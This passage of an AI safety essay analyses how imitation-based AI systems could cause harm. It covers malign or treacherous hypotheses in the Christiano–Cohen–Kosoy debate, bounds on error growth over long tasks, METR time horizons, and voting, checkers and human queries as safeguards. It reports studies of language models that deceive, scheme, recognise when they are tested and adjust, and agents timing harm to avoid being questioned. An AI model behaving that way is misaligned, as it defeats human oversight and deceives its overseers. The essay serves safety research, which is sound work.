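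A ratio that large doesn't require a large difference in length. If the models are a trillion bits long, a 100-bit difference is one part in ten billion, and Christiano thought it would be surprising if the shortest honest and treacherous models were closer in length than that. Cohen's best guess was that the honest model is shorter.

Cohen also pointed out that one question is enough to stop a single malign hypothesis, however much weight it has. Christiano replied that if a malign hypothesis is 100 bits shorter than the truth, there must be around $2^{100}$ others that are also shorter, because adding extra bits to it produces variants. But padding that doesn't change the hypothesis's predictions would not require more questions, since one question stops all the variants that err at the same moment. The number of questions depends on how many variants err at different moments.

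Cohen expected the agents to cluster at the best opportunities for harm. Spreading out would wear down the humans who answer the questions, but no individual agent gains by choosing a worse moment to help the others. Christiano thought competent agents would avoid moments when they expected a question. If there are a billion agents and humans can answer a billion questions, we should expect at least as much harm as an agent could do at the billionth-best opportunity. Cohen answered that the imitator doesn't have to guess which moments are dangerous, because the agent's error triggers the question.

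That answer requires the true policy to be among those the imitator consults. Another participant imagined ten billion equally plausible policies, all of which, except the true one, would kill the demonstrator at the same moment. If Cohen's cautious imitator has its threshold $\alpha$ set to 0.0001, it consults only 10,000 of them, and the chance that these include the true policy is one in a million. If they don't include it, they all agree, and the imitator acts without asking the demonstrator. Setting $\alpha$ below one in ten billion would keep every policy and prevent the killing, but the designer would have to know to set it that low.

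Kosoy argued that a huge ratio would mean we almost certainly live in a malign simulation, which would make AI risk the least of our problems. Kosoy later withdrew this argument because a malign hypothesis can save bits in describing where the AI's data come from, even if the hypothesis is false. It does so by explaining why the AI is in a position worth attacking. Kosoy suggested a different prior that would let honest hypotheses describe the data's origin in fewer bits too. Christiano feared that an attacker could exploit any remaining gap.

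### Would training find such a model?

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that training is very unlikely to find a dangerous model in the first place. Their proposed system estimates whether statements are true and does not imitate people, partly because they think a system that imitates people may pick up human drives. They group all possible predictors by how well they score in training and prove that

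$$P(\text{training yields a dangerous predictor}) \le C \cdot R.$$

Here $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and $C$ limits how much training can increase that share. If $R$ were one in a trillion and $C$ were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a billion. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because a harmful plan needs many coordinated mistakes, and that $C$ is small because training never rewards a prediction for its consequences.

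Christiano's and Kosoy's arguments cast doubt on the second claim. If agent-like hypotheses are simpler than honest ones and training favours simplicity, $C$ could be enormous even without any reward for consequences. The theorem also doesn't cover honest, uncoordinated mistakes or harms that a single wrong prediction could cause, such as when an undirected error at one keystroke destroys the laboratory's data.

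Counting bits may also not be the right way to predict what a neural network will learn. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) distinguishes a program's length from the kind of simplicity that Bayesian learning favours in models such as neural networks. That kind of simplicity depends, roughly, on how many settings of the weights give nearly the same predictions. A hypothesis that is 100 bits shorter as a program might have no advantage in a network, or a larger advantage than the 100 bits would imply.

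Networks can learn some of the abilities an agent would need. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that ordinary training on suitable worked examples can teach a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to search through a graph. The distance it can look ahead roughly doubles with each extra layer. But searching for a target given in its input does not give a network a goal of its own.

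The behaviour of finished models provides more direct evidence. According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), researchers have found deceptive behaviour in five families of language models that nobody had designed to deceive, and further training reduced this behaviour without eliminating it. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that some models recognise when they are being tested and adjust what they do, which a model would need to do to hide a goal until it could act on it. *LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage* (2026) compared six languages and found more scheming in those with less training text. That would fit the idea that models depart further from human behaviour where data are scarce, but six languages is a very small sample, and weaker safety training outside English could also explain the result.

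These findings show that models can deceive, but are weak evidence about pure imitation because reinforcement learning after the imitation stage can reward deception directly. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) offers another explanation, that models misbehave in some experiments to please the researchers. People also lie, so an imitator that lies as often as they do in the same situations is not making an error. Cohen and Hutter similarly argue that an imitator continuing a story about a superintelligence taking over the world can write only the sort of plan that a human author could devise, which would not work.

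Christiano offered some evidence on the other side in the discussion with Kosoy. It was much easier to get language models to plan by having them imitate people who plan than by giving them a prediction task that required solving a hard problem. This suggests that the models planned as a result of imitating people, rather than in order to imitate them. Christiano took each stronger model of this kind as weak evidence that any change would come later. But Kosoy's argument predicts the change only once a model can reason from the wider world to the workings of a brain, so earlier models would look the same whether or not Kosoy is right.

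## How does the risk grow with the length of the task?

An imitator with no goals of its own can still cause a disaster if it works for long enough. Suppose every step has the same probability $d$ of doing irreversible harm, whatever happened before it. The chance of harm somewhere in a task of $H$ steps is then

$$1-(1-d)^H,$$

which is close to $dH$ as long as $dH$ is small. To keep the risk below 1% over a million steps, $d$ has to be about one in 100 million. Testers would need about 300 million harmless steps, or 15,000 of the researcher's working days, to be 95% confident that it is.

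The formula applies only to errors that nobody can undo. If the researcher's imitator gets 1% of its keystrokes wrong, it makes 200 errors a day. Most are typos. A few waste an afternoon, such as running an analysis on the wrong file, but someone can rerun the analysis. If one error in a million is irreversible, $d$ is one in 100 million. Another imitator with the same 1% error rate could have a $d$ a thousand times higher, so we can learn very little about this risk from an ordinary error rate.

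Humans also have a $d$. If the researcher destroys the laboratory's data on one day in 100,000, the rate is about once in two billion keystrokes. The table gives the risk of at least one irreversible error at that rate and at two higher rates.

| Amount of work | 1 in 2 billion (researcher) | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.001% | 0.02% | 2% |
| Sixty-day project | 0.06% | 1.2% | 70% |
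| Three years | 0.75% | 14% | nearly 100% |
| 1,000 copies for three years | 99.9% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

If errors are independent and the risks are small, an imitator with 20 times the researcher's $d$ has about 20 times the researcher's risk, however long the task is. But the same multiple matters more in a long task. The difference between a 0.001% and a 0.02% risk in a day is negligible, while the difference between 0.75% and 14% over three years is serious.

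### Errors that lead to other errors

The formula can greatly underestimate the risk if $d$ comes from familiar situations and an early error takes the imitator out of them. Imagine a car that imitates a good driver. The driver hardly ever touches the verge, so the recordings barely show how to steer back from it. Until the car makes its first mistake, it meets the same situations as the driver and goes wrong with some small probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. In the worst case, every step after the first mistake is bad as well. The chance of at least one mistake by step $h$ is at most $h\varepsilon$, so the expected number of bad steps is at most

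$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} h\varepsilon \approx \frac{\varepsilon H^2}{2}.$$

Ross and Bagnell proved a similar bound, $\varepsilon H^2$, in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). It is twice as large because they limit only the average error rate, so the errors might all come early, when they affect the most steps.

If the car makes ten decisions a second and $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, an hour's drive has up to about 650 bad steps on average. A two-hour drive has up to about 2,600, so doubling the length quadruples this upper limit.

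If the car can always get back to familiar situations within $k$ steps, each mistake causes at most $k$ bad steps. The total is then at most $\varepsilon k H$ on average, which grows only in proportion to the length of the drive. With five seconds to recover, the car averages 1.8 bad steps in a one-hour drive and 3.6 in a two-hour drive. But the car itself has to be able to recover, which is hard to learn from recordings of nearly perfect driving.

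The same calculation works for irreversible harm. Suppose the researcher's imitator strays into an unfamiliar situation once in ten million keystrokes, and each keystroke there has a one-in-a-million chance of doing irreversible harm. If it never recovers, straying adds about 5 percentage points to the risk of a sixty-day project and about 14 to the risk of a 120-day one. If it recovers within 100 keystrokes, straying adds only 0.001 and 0.002 percentage points. How quickly an imitator recovers can therefore matter far more than how often it strays.

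Foster and colleagues' bound avoids this growth because it does not start from an error rate per step, but it requires the demonstrator's policy to be in the model class. If the policy is not in the class, the bound can again depend on the task's length through the approximation factor.

### Exponential growth in physical control

Errors can grow faster still when actions are continuous quantities, such as steering angles or forces. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that there are stable systems with smooth, predictable experts where any smooth, deterministic imitator does exponentially worse in action than on the expert's recordings. If $\varepsilon_{\text{rec}}$ is its error on the recordings, its error over $H$ steps of acting for itself is at least of order

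$$C^H \varepsilon_{\text{rec}}, \qquad C > 1.$$

As a simplified example, suppose a robot arm's motors pull it back towards its intended path, so that any deviation shrinks by 10% per step if nobody interferes. The expert's corrections shrink it even faster, so the arm is almost always on its path in the recordings. An imitator can therefore match the recorded actions nearly perfectly and still react wrongly to a deviation. If its reaction makes deviations grow by 10% per step, a deviation of a hundredth of a millimetre becomes about 14 centimetres after 100 steps, whereas it would have shrunk with no imitator at all.

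This is less of a problem with keystrokes than with steering, because an imitator can press exactly the key that the researcher would have pressed but can almost never choose exactly the same steering angle. Small deviations in steering are therefore present from the first step, and the outcome depends on whether the system shrinks or magnifies them.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analysed two remedies that robotics engineers already use. In one, action chunking, the imitator chooses a sequence of actions and carries out all of them before observing the system again. If the system is stable without feedback, deviations shrink during the sequence. The robot arm's deviation would shrink to about 12% of its size over 20 steps if the imitator did not react to it. Zhang and colleagues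 proved that long enough chunks prevent the exponential growth in such systems.

For other systems, such as a pole that someone has to keep balanced, the imitator has to watch constantly. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that no method that learns only from ordinary recordings of the expert can then avoid exponential growth in error in every case. Zhang and colleagues analysed a remedy that adds random disturbances to some of the expert's actions and records how the expert responds. The learner then sees how to correct the deviations that would otherwise grow. In a simulated running task, this did about as well as more elaborate methods that go back to the expert repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues' proof still assumes that the expert can recover from small disturbances.

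These results matter most for robots and for an AI that imitates a researcher and directly controls laboratory equipment. The second remedy could also be adapted to office work. Engineers could insert mistakes into the researcher's files and record the repairs. That would be reasonable with copies of the files, but nobody would want to destroy the only copy of a dataset to record how the researcher responds.

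### Language models that see their own mistakes

Base models drift away from human text, as described earlier, which suggests that language models do worse when they continue from their own output. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated one cause with a very simple task. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

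All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best of the first group tested, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take about 69 turns to make a mistake in half of its runs. Sinha and colleagues also checked whether each new total followed from the previous one, even if the previous one was wrong. This accuracy fell as the task went on, so the models were making new mistakes more often, as well as carrying old ones forward.

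The drop in accuracy might have come just from the longer conversation. To check, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones containing a chosen proportion of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so length alone had an effect. Accuracy fell further as the proportion of errors rose, an effect they call "self-conditioning".

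The effect of length mostly disappeared in larger models. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. But they still showed self-conditioning, getting worse when the history contained errors.

The effect on a long task depends on how many further mistakes each mistake causes. If the average is $m$, and each of those causes $m$ more in turn, one original mistake leads to a total of

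$$1 + m + m^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-m}$$

when $m$ is less than 1. The total is 2 if $m$ is 0.5 and 10 if $m$ is 0.9. In a task much longer than the time it takes for mistakes to have their effect, errors then still grow in proportion to length, only faster. If $m$ is 1 or more, they keep multiplying until the task ends or nearly every step is wrong. Sinha and colleagues did not measure $m$, and it would probably differ greatly from task to task.

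Self-conditioning may even be accurate imitation when a model is trained on many writers. If a page of human arithmetic contains many mistakes, the next line is more likely to contain one too, and the model should predict that. But self-conditioning is a fault in a model that is supposed to copy one careful researcher, who would notice the mistakes and slow down.

The effect persisted when ordinary models were prompted to reason step by step, but it disappeared in models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. With their "thinking" mode on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may have shifted these models away from continuing the text and toward getting the task right. Or the models may have worked out each turn afresh, since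 their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models that did not reason. If the first explanation is correct, training that goes beyond imitation removed the effect, so a pure imitator might still show it.

Even models trained to reason can make more errors on the same steps when the task is longer. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) tested two open reasoning models on a chain of calculations. At each step, the model had to multiply the previous number by an entry from one list, then add an entry from another. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B got the same 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed. For the other model, gpt-oss-20b, accuracy on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the chain grew from 48 steps to 96.

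The longer lists in the prompt caused most of the fall for Qwen3-8B and about half for gpt-oss-20b, although they added only 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's prompt. So the same step can be riskier in a longer task even before anything has gone wrong. An error rate measured in one-day tasks may underestimate the rate on the first day of a sixty-day project. However, both this task and the running-total task are artificial, and their errors are harmless wrong sums.

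### Errors that cluster

Dependence between errors can also make a long task safer. Suppose an imitator makes errors at an average rate of 0.1% per step in tasks of 1,000 steps, or one error per run on average. If the errors are independent, the proportion of runs with no errors is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

If the same number of errors all fall in 1% of the runs, each of those runs has about 100 errors and the other 99% have none. When any one error would be a disaster, this clustering reduces a run's chance of disaster from 63% to 1%.

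In general, if each step has a probability $d$ of irreversible harm, averaged over everything that might have happened before it, then

$$d \le P(\text{harm in } H \text{ steps}) \le dH,$$

whatever the pattern of dependence. Risk is near the lower limit if harm comes in clusters and near the upper limit if it is spread across runs. Independent errors are already close to the upper limit when $dH$ is small, so dependence can do little damage once $d$ is fixed. The car on the verge is dangerous because its mistakes raise $d$ itself above the rate in the recordings.

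However, clustering raises the risk of harms that require many errors together. If it takes ten errors in one run to cause a disaster, the risk in the example is about one in nine million with independent errors and 1% with clustered ones. Clustering also makes it more likely that many copies of one imitator will fail together. Suppose 1,000 copies do the same job in different laboratories, and each has a 1% chance of deleting its laboratory's data. If they fail independently, about ten laboratories lose their data. If they all share one misunderstanding, there is a 99% chance that no laboratory loses its data and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. Which case is worse depends on whether the world could cope with losing all the data at once.

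Real failures do cluster by task. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, runs each task several times. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent based on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third. So a system with an average success rate near 50% can be reliable on many tasks and unable to do many others at all.

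### What time horizons imply

METR's "time horizon" is not the number of steps $H$. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which an AI system has a given chance of success. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a very simple model fitted METR's early results fairly well. In this model, the system has a constant "hazard", meaning that it is equally likely to fail in each minute of human working time, provided it has not failed already. If $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

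$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

The 50% horizon is then a half-life. A system with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. Ord thought this would make sense if long tasks consisted of many subtasks and failing any one of them meant failing the whole task.

Under this constant-hazard model, the 99% horizon is about one sixty-ninth of the 50% horizon ($\ln 0.99/\ln 0.5$). In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. A constant hazard would put the 99% horizon at about 23 minutes and the 99.9% horizon at just over two minutes. They also found that 50% horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued and the constant-hazard model held, the 99% horizon would reach 27 hours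 in a little under two years.

The figure of 23 minutes is very uncertain because METR has not measured 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, could not confidently measure horizons even at 95%. They found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas under a constant hazard they would be about three times shorter.

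By February 2026 Ord had changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that fitted the more flexible curve

$$S(t) = \exp\!\big[-(t/\lambda)^k\big].$$

The hazard is constant if $k=1$ and falls during the task if $k<1$. Hamilton estimated $k$ at about 0.6 for AI systems and about 0.37 for humans. A $k$ below 1 means more success on very long tasks than a constant hazard predicts, but less on short ones. With $k=0.6$, a 50% horizon of 27 hours implies a 99% horizon of about 1.4 minutes. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives 99% horizons about 20 times longer. Ord concludes that these horizons are "deeply uncertain".

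A falling hazard in such a fit does not show that systems become more reliable as a task goes on. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and half have a half-life of ten hours, with a constant hazard in each. The overall success rate is 41% for four-hour tasks and 29% for eight-hour tasks, whereas a single constant hazard would predict 17% for the eight-hour tasks. The hazard appears to fall because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from tasks with the ten-hour half-life. Ord mentioned this possibility in 2025, and Zhao proves that success rates at different lengths can't rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

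Zhao used repeated runs of the same task, which contain more information, and found signs of a rising hazard for the five strongest models in METR's first set of data. In a later set, the pattern appeared for nine of the ten strongest models, but for none of them when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The interpretation also assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one, which was false in the experiments with chains of numbers. So we don't know whether the hazard within a task rises, falls or stays the same.

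The figure of 23 minutes is also doubtful because a small change in the required success rate could move the horizon by many minutes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks lasting two minutes and tasks lasting 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI systems.

More importantly for safety, all these numbers measure failure at a task, not harm. A system might fail to fix a bug in 27 hours without doing any harm, or fix it and pass the test despite deleting someone's files along the way. On Ord's reading of the data, the people in METR's tests also failed about half the time on tasks of around an hour and a half. Systems with 27-hour horizons are clearly doing something other than copying those people, and most of their training has gone beyond imitation.

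Estimating harm from these figures requires knowing what share of failures is irreversible. If it were one in a thousand, a system with a 50% chance of failing at a 27-hour task would do irreversible harm in about one such task in 2,000. Splitting the work into 69 pieces of about 23 minutes would make each piece 99% reliable under Ord's first model, but splitting alone would not make the whole task safer, because the pieces would still produce about 0.69 failures on average, and one in a thousand of those would be irreversible.

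### Vast amounts of work

Some proposals for using imitators safely involve far more work than any of these tests. In one, we copy a trusted person, run the copy a million times faster than a human brain, and give it a year to solve a problem that we can't solve ourselves. Yudkowsky objects that we will not have an exact copy in time, and that imperfect copies will kill us if they do vast amounts of work. He broadly accepted a summary in which imperfect copies doing such work would kill us even if the copying errors were random.

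A million years of the researcher's work would be about five trillion keystrokes. To keep the risk of irreversible harm below 1%, $d$ would have to be below about one in 500 trillion. Even an exact copy of the researcher would destroy the laboratory's data about 2,500 times in that time. That would be expensive, but it would not kill everyone, so Yudkowsky's claim must be about a kind of harm that the imitator causes much more often than the human.

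There is some evidence that the human rate is low. Together, the world's eight billion people live about a million years every hour, and none of them has yet destroyed humanity. Nearly all of them lacked the means, however, and they were not all working on one project. But if humans cause such disasters this rarely, almost all the imitator's risk would come from imitation error, as it does in the additive bound.

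Whether random errors would be enough to cause a catastrophe depends on how many it takes. If it takes ten particular wrong actions, each with an independent probability of 1%, then even five trillion opportunities give a total risk of only about one in 20 million. If a single wrong keystroke is enough, five trillion keystrokes are extremely dangerous. For random errors, the claim therefore assumes that the imitator often works in situations where one or two slips could cause a catastrophe. The claim would not need that assumption if the errors shared a cause or served a goal.

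Research could create such situations even if the imitator controls nothing dangerous. Suppose its task is to design a powerful AI system, and the argument that the design is safe has 10,000 essential steps. If each step has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong, there is a 63% chance that the argument contains a mistake. Most mistakes would spoil the argument without making the design deadly, but one might do both, and people who could not have produced the argument might not notice it. This seems to me the most plausible version of Yudkowsky's claim, and it assumes that nobody corrects the mistakes before someone relies on the work.

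## Can checking, voting or asking a human make long research safe?

A system can be far more reliable than its parts if something corrects each error before it spreads. Suppose a signal passes through a chain of electronic components, each of which flips it 1% of the time. After 100 components the signal is wrong about 43% of the time, and as the chain grows longer the error rate approaches 50%. In lectures given in 1952 and published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to stop errors from accumulating this way.

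The basic device is a component that takes three separately computed copies of a signal and passes on the majority value. If each copy is independently wrong with probability $\eta$, and the component itself fails with probability $\varepsilon$, its output is wrong with probability

$$\eta' = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3).$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, repeating this at every stage keeps the error near 1.03%, however long the chain is. To reduce the remaining error, von Neumann carried each signal on a bundle of many wires. Leverentz and Thomas (2018), in *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms*, summarise his result that enough redundancy can drive the probability of error to zero. The components must fail independently and be fairly reliable to begin with. If $\varepsilon$ is above one sixth, the three-copy scheme can't stop the signal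 from decaying.

An imitator's error floor resembles $\varepsilon$ in that more recordings can't lower it. Redundancy might still stop the errors from accumulating.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues tried this with a language model in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that got each move right 99.9% of the time would make about 1,000 mistakes, and its chance of making none would be less than one in $10^{455}$.

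Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a fresh call of a small OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-mini. Each call received only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, so a long history could not confuse it. The system sampled answers for a move until one of them led every other by $k = 3$ votes. If the model is right with probability $p$, and all its wrong answers on a move are the same (the worst case), the chance of getting all $s$ moves right is

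$$\left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}.$$

With $p = 0.999$ and $k = 3$, this is about 99.9%. If $p$ were 0.99, a lead of four votes would still give about 99%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so much longer tasks would need only slightly more votes per move. In the actual run, the system made no errors.

The formula assumes that votes on the same move are independent, but they were not quite independent. About 10% of answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with roughly 0.1% of shorter ones. The system therefore discarded long or badly formatted answers. Without these filters, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than the one or two expected if votes were independent. Even with the filters, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

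Voting worked because the right answer to every move was more likely than any particular wrong one. If the model had given the same wrong answer to a single move 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time, voting would have selected the wrong answer 77% of the time and ruined the solution. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy and divided the task into moves in advance. Their experiment is strong evidence that a model with a fixed error rate can carry out a very long plan, but not that it can devise one. They say it is not yet known which important problems can be divided into such small steps.

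### When there is no single right answer

A researcher deciding what to do next usually has several good options, so independent copies of an imitator may all choose well and still disagree. In 2016 Christiano proposed reliability amplification, a form of voting for this situation, because his plan combined many imitators and combining them makes errors more likely. If ten agents each fail 1% of the time and any failure spoils the result, the group fails almost 10% of the time.

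In Christiano's scheme, three copies discuss a decision, each proposes an action, and all three vote on which proposals to approve. The system picks at random among the proposals with the most approval. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of being malicious, two or more are malicious only about 0.03% of the time. Exactly one is malicious about 3% of the time, and the result depends on whether the two good copies can recognise each other's proposals as good. If they can't, the system picks the bad proposal a third of the time, and its overall failure rate is still about 1%.

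A sequence of decisions is harder because three good copies may have three different plans, and an action that makes sense under one may be useless under another. If the system follows one copy's plan and that copy later fails, the others don't know how to continue. Christiano says the copies must therefore work out a shared plan that any of them could carry on. He also assumes that they have similar abilities, because a malicious agent much cleverer than the other two could probably talk them into a bad choice. He thought that without some such method, cascading failures could make it impossible to build a powerful system out of weaker ones.

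A commenter objected that the scheme assumes a small chance of failure on every question. If each copy gets a question wrong 60% of the time, a majority of five gets it wrong 68% of the time. Voting makes an imitator more reliable on questions it usually gets right, but less reliable on questions it usually gets wrong.

### Mistakes that copies share

Suppose five copies of the researcher's imitator vote on whether a procedure is safe, and each is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.12% of the time. Now suppose all the copies are wrong together in 1% of cases, while each copy's total error rate stays at 5%. The majority is then wrong about 1.1% of the time, and adding more copies can never bring this below 1%.

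| Number of copies | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, one point shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.73% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 1.1% |
| 15 | 0.00002% | 1.0% |

Testing a single copy can't show which column applies, because its error rate is 5% in both. The correlation between two copies' errors in the last column is about 0.19, below the 0.26 to 0.36 that Gorbett and colleagues measured between and within model families.

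*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for how much extra voters help. If each of $N$ voters is right with probability $p$ and their errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the share who are right is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\big(1 + (N-1)\rho\big).$$

At a correlation of 0.19, a thousand voters have about the same variance as five independent ones.

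Sharing can also be a matter of degree. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), whether a model errs depends partly on a factor common to all the models and partly on its own noise. The common factor might be how misleading a question is. As the number of models grows, the majority's error rate approaches

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(e)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where $e$ is one model's error rate, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\rho$ is now the share of the variation that comes from the common factor. With $e$ at 5%, the limit is 1% if the common factor accounts for half the variation and 0.05% if it accounts for a quarter. So voting can still help a great deal when errors are partly shared.

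Voting has helped in practice. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a study in which sampling several chains of reasoning and taking the most common answer raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points, but adds that the benefit shrinks as the model improves. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Weaker models lowered the vote's accuracy, but if errors had been independent, even 15 models that were each right 75% of the time would have produced a correct majority about 98% of the time.

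Voting among copies of one imitator helps least with the errors that come from its floor. The imitator that sees only the last hour of activity, for example, uses a faulty dataset on half of the Thursdays that follow a warning, and a majority vote of five copies also uses it half the time. Voting removes mistakes that vary from one sample to the next, but this mistake occurs because every copy lacks the same information.

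Voting can even add a systematic error to a perfect imitation. Suppose the researcher inspects the backup drive on one day in ten, chosen at random, and the imitator copies this exactly. If five copies voted each day, a majority would choose to inspect the drive on fewer than one day in 100. Voting suppresses anything the human does only occasionally, including precautions.

### Asking the human

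When copies or models disagree, the system could ask the researcher instead of trusting the majority. Cohen and colleagues' cautious imitator does this, but its protection depends on the researcher's true policy being among its models.

If no model in the class matches the researcher, they can all agree and all be wrong. On a Thursday after a warning, every model that sees only the last hour gives the faulty dataset a probability of one half. Under the cautious imitator's rule, the probability of asking is then

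$$1 - (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.$$

So it uses the faulty dataset half the time and never asks a human. More recordings make this worse, if anything, because they bring the models closer to the same wrong answer.

The models might instead have different gaps. One may have learned that the researcher never runs jobs on a certain server, and another that the researcher never emails patient data. If the imitator consults both, each can prompt a question that the other would not. But a model stays in use only if it predicts everyday keystrokes well, so the one that learned the server rule may be dropped during months when nobody uses that server.

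This suggests choosing models that differ in what they can observe, rather than adding more copies of the same kind. A single model that could read the whole week's emails would disagree with the others on Thursday, and the imitator would then ask a human. But designers can add the missing information only if they know or guess what it is.

Human time is also limited. A thousand copies working at the researcher's speed make 20 million keystrokes a day. If they ask a question once every 10,000 keystrokes, the researcher gets 2,000 questions a day and, working eight hours, has about 14 seconds for each. Someone who hasn't followed the work may not be able to answer well in that time.

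### Research with and without a checker

Shared errors matter much less if a sound checker, one that never accepts a wrong result, can test the work. An error floor then slows the work but doesn't lead to false results. If only one attempt in ten at some step is correct, the system needs ten attempts on average, and the checker rejects the wrong ones.

Mathematics has such checkers. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a computer verifies every step. Mathematicians have used similar systems to check very long proofs. In 2014 a team led by Thomas Hales finished a computer-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. Human referees had been unable to check every part of the original proof. If the first draft of a million-line proof had an error in one line in 1,000, it would contain 1,000 errors, but once corrected and passed by the checker,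 it would be as sound as a proof that had no errors to begin with. This is true whether a person or an AI system found the proof.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, which is much easier than reading the proof. The checker tests only the proof, so it would not detect an agent deleting someone's files while writing the proof.

Most research has no sound checker, and an imperfect one becomes less useful as the research gets harder. Suppose that a fraction $r$ of attempts are right, and that the checker accepts all of these but also accepts a fraction $a$ of the wrong ones. The share of accepted results that are wrong is

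$$\frac{(1-r)a}{r + (1-r)a}.$$

If the checker accepts 1% of wrong results ($a$ = 1%) and half the attempts are right, about 1% of accepted results are wrong. If only one attempt in 100 is right, about half the accepted results are wrong, and if only one in 1,000 is right, 91% are. When right attempts are that rare, retrying until something passes usually yields a wrong result that the checker failed to catch.

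Using a model as the checker brings back the problem of shared errors. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) presents a theory of how networks of agents can correct one another, and describes the million-step experiment as an example of the same principle. But the theory assumes that a part may fail to answer but never gives a wrong answer, so it doesn't cover general debate between language models, whose messages can be persuasive and "confidently wrong".

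Kim and colleagues point out that the correlations they measured matter when one language model judges another's work. A reviewer that shares the author's misconceptions is likely to approve mistakes it would have made itself, and adding reviewers of the same type can't remove these errors.

Models also tend to be lenient when they check individual steps. For *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), human experts labelled 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs of AI agents using tools such as search engines and command lines. When 20 language models labelled the same steps as correct, neutral or wrong, they leaned towards "correct" and had trouble distinguishing harmless exploration from error. Even the experts disagreed on about one step in nine before discussing it. The models' judgements still helped to pick the best of several attempts. But Fan and colleagues point out that a mistake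 in mathematics can usually be undone by going back, whereas an agent may already have sent an email or deleted a file.

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, survey 1,547 papers on AI agents that do long tasks. They report that a model that tries to correct its own reasoning doesn't reliably improve it without outside information. They also warn that the step-by-step scores used to train agents and those used to evaluate them may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. If a shared assumption is wrong, an agent could learn to satisfy it in training and then pass the evaluation by satisfying it again.

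### Errors that give no signal

A checker may also miss an omission, because omissions can leave no trace to examine. *ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put 14 AI agents in a shared survival game for seven hours. Agents usually recovered when the game reported a problem. Every agent that ran out of food eventually found some, and every agent whose building site was rejected eventually chose a valid one, though one was first rejected 468 times.

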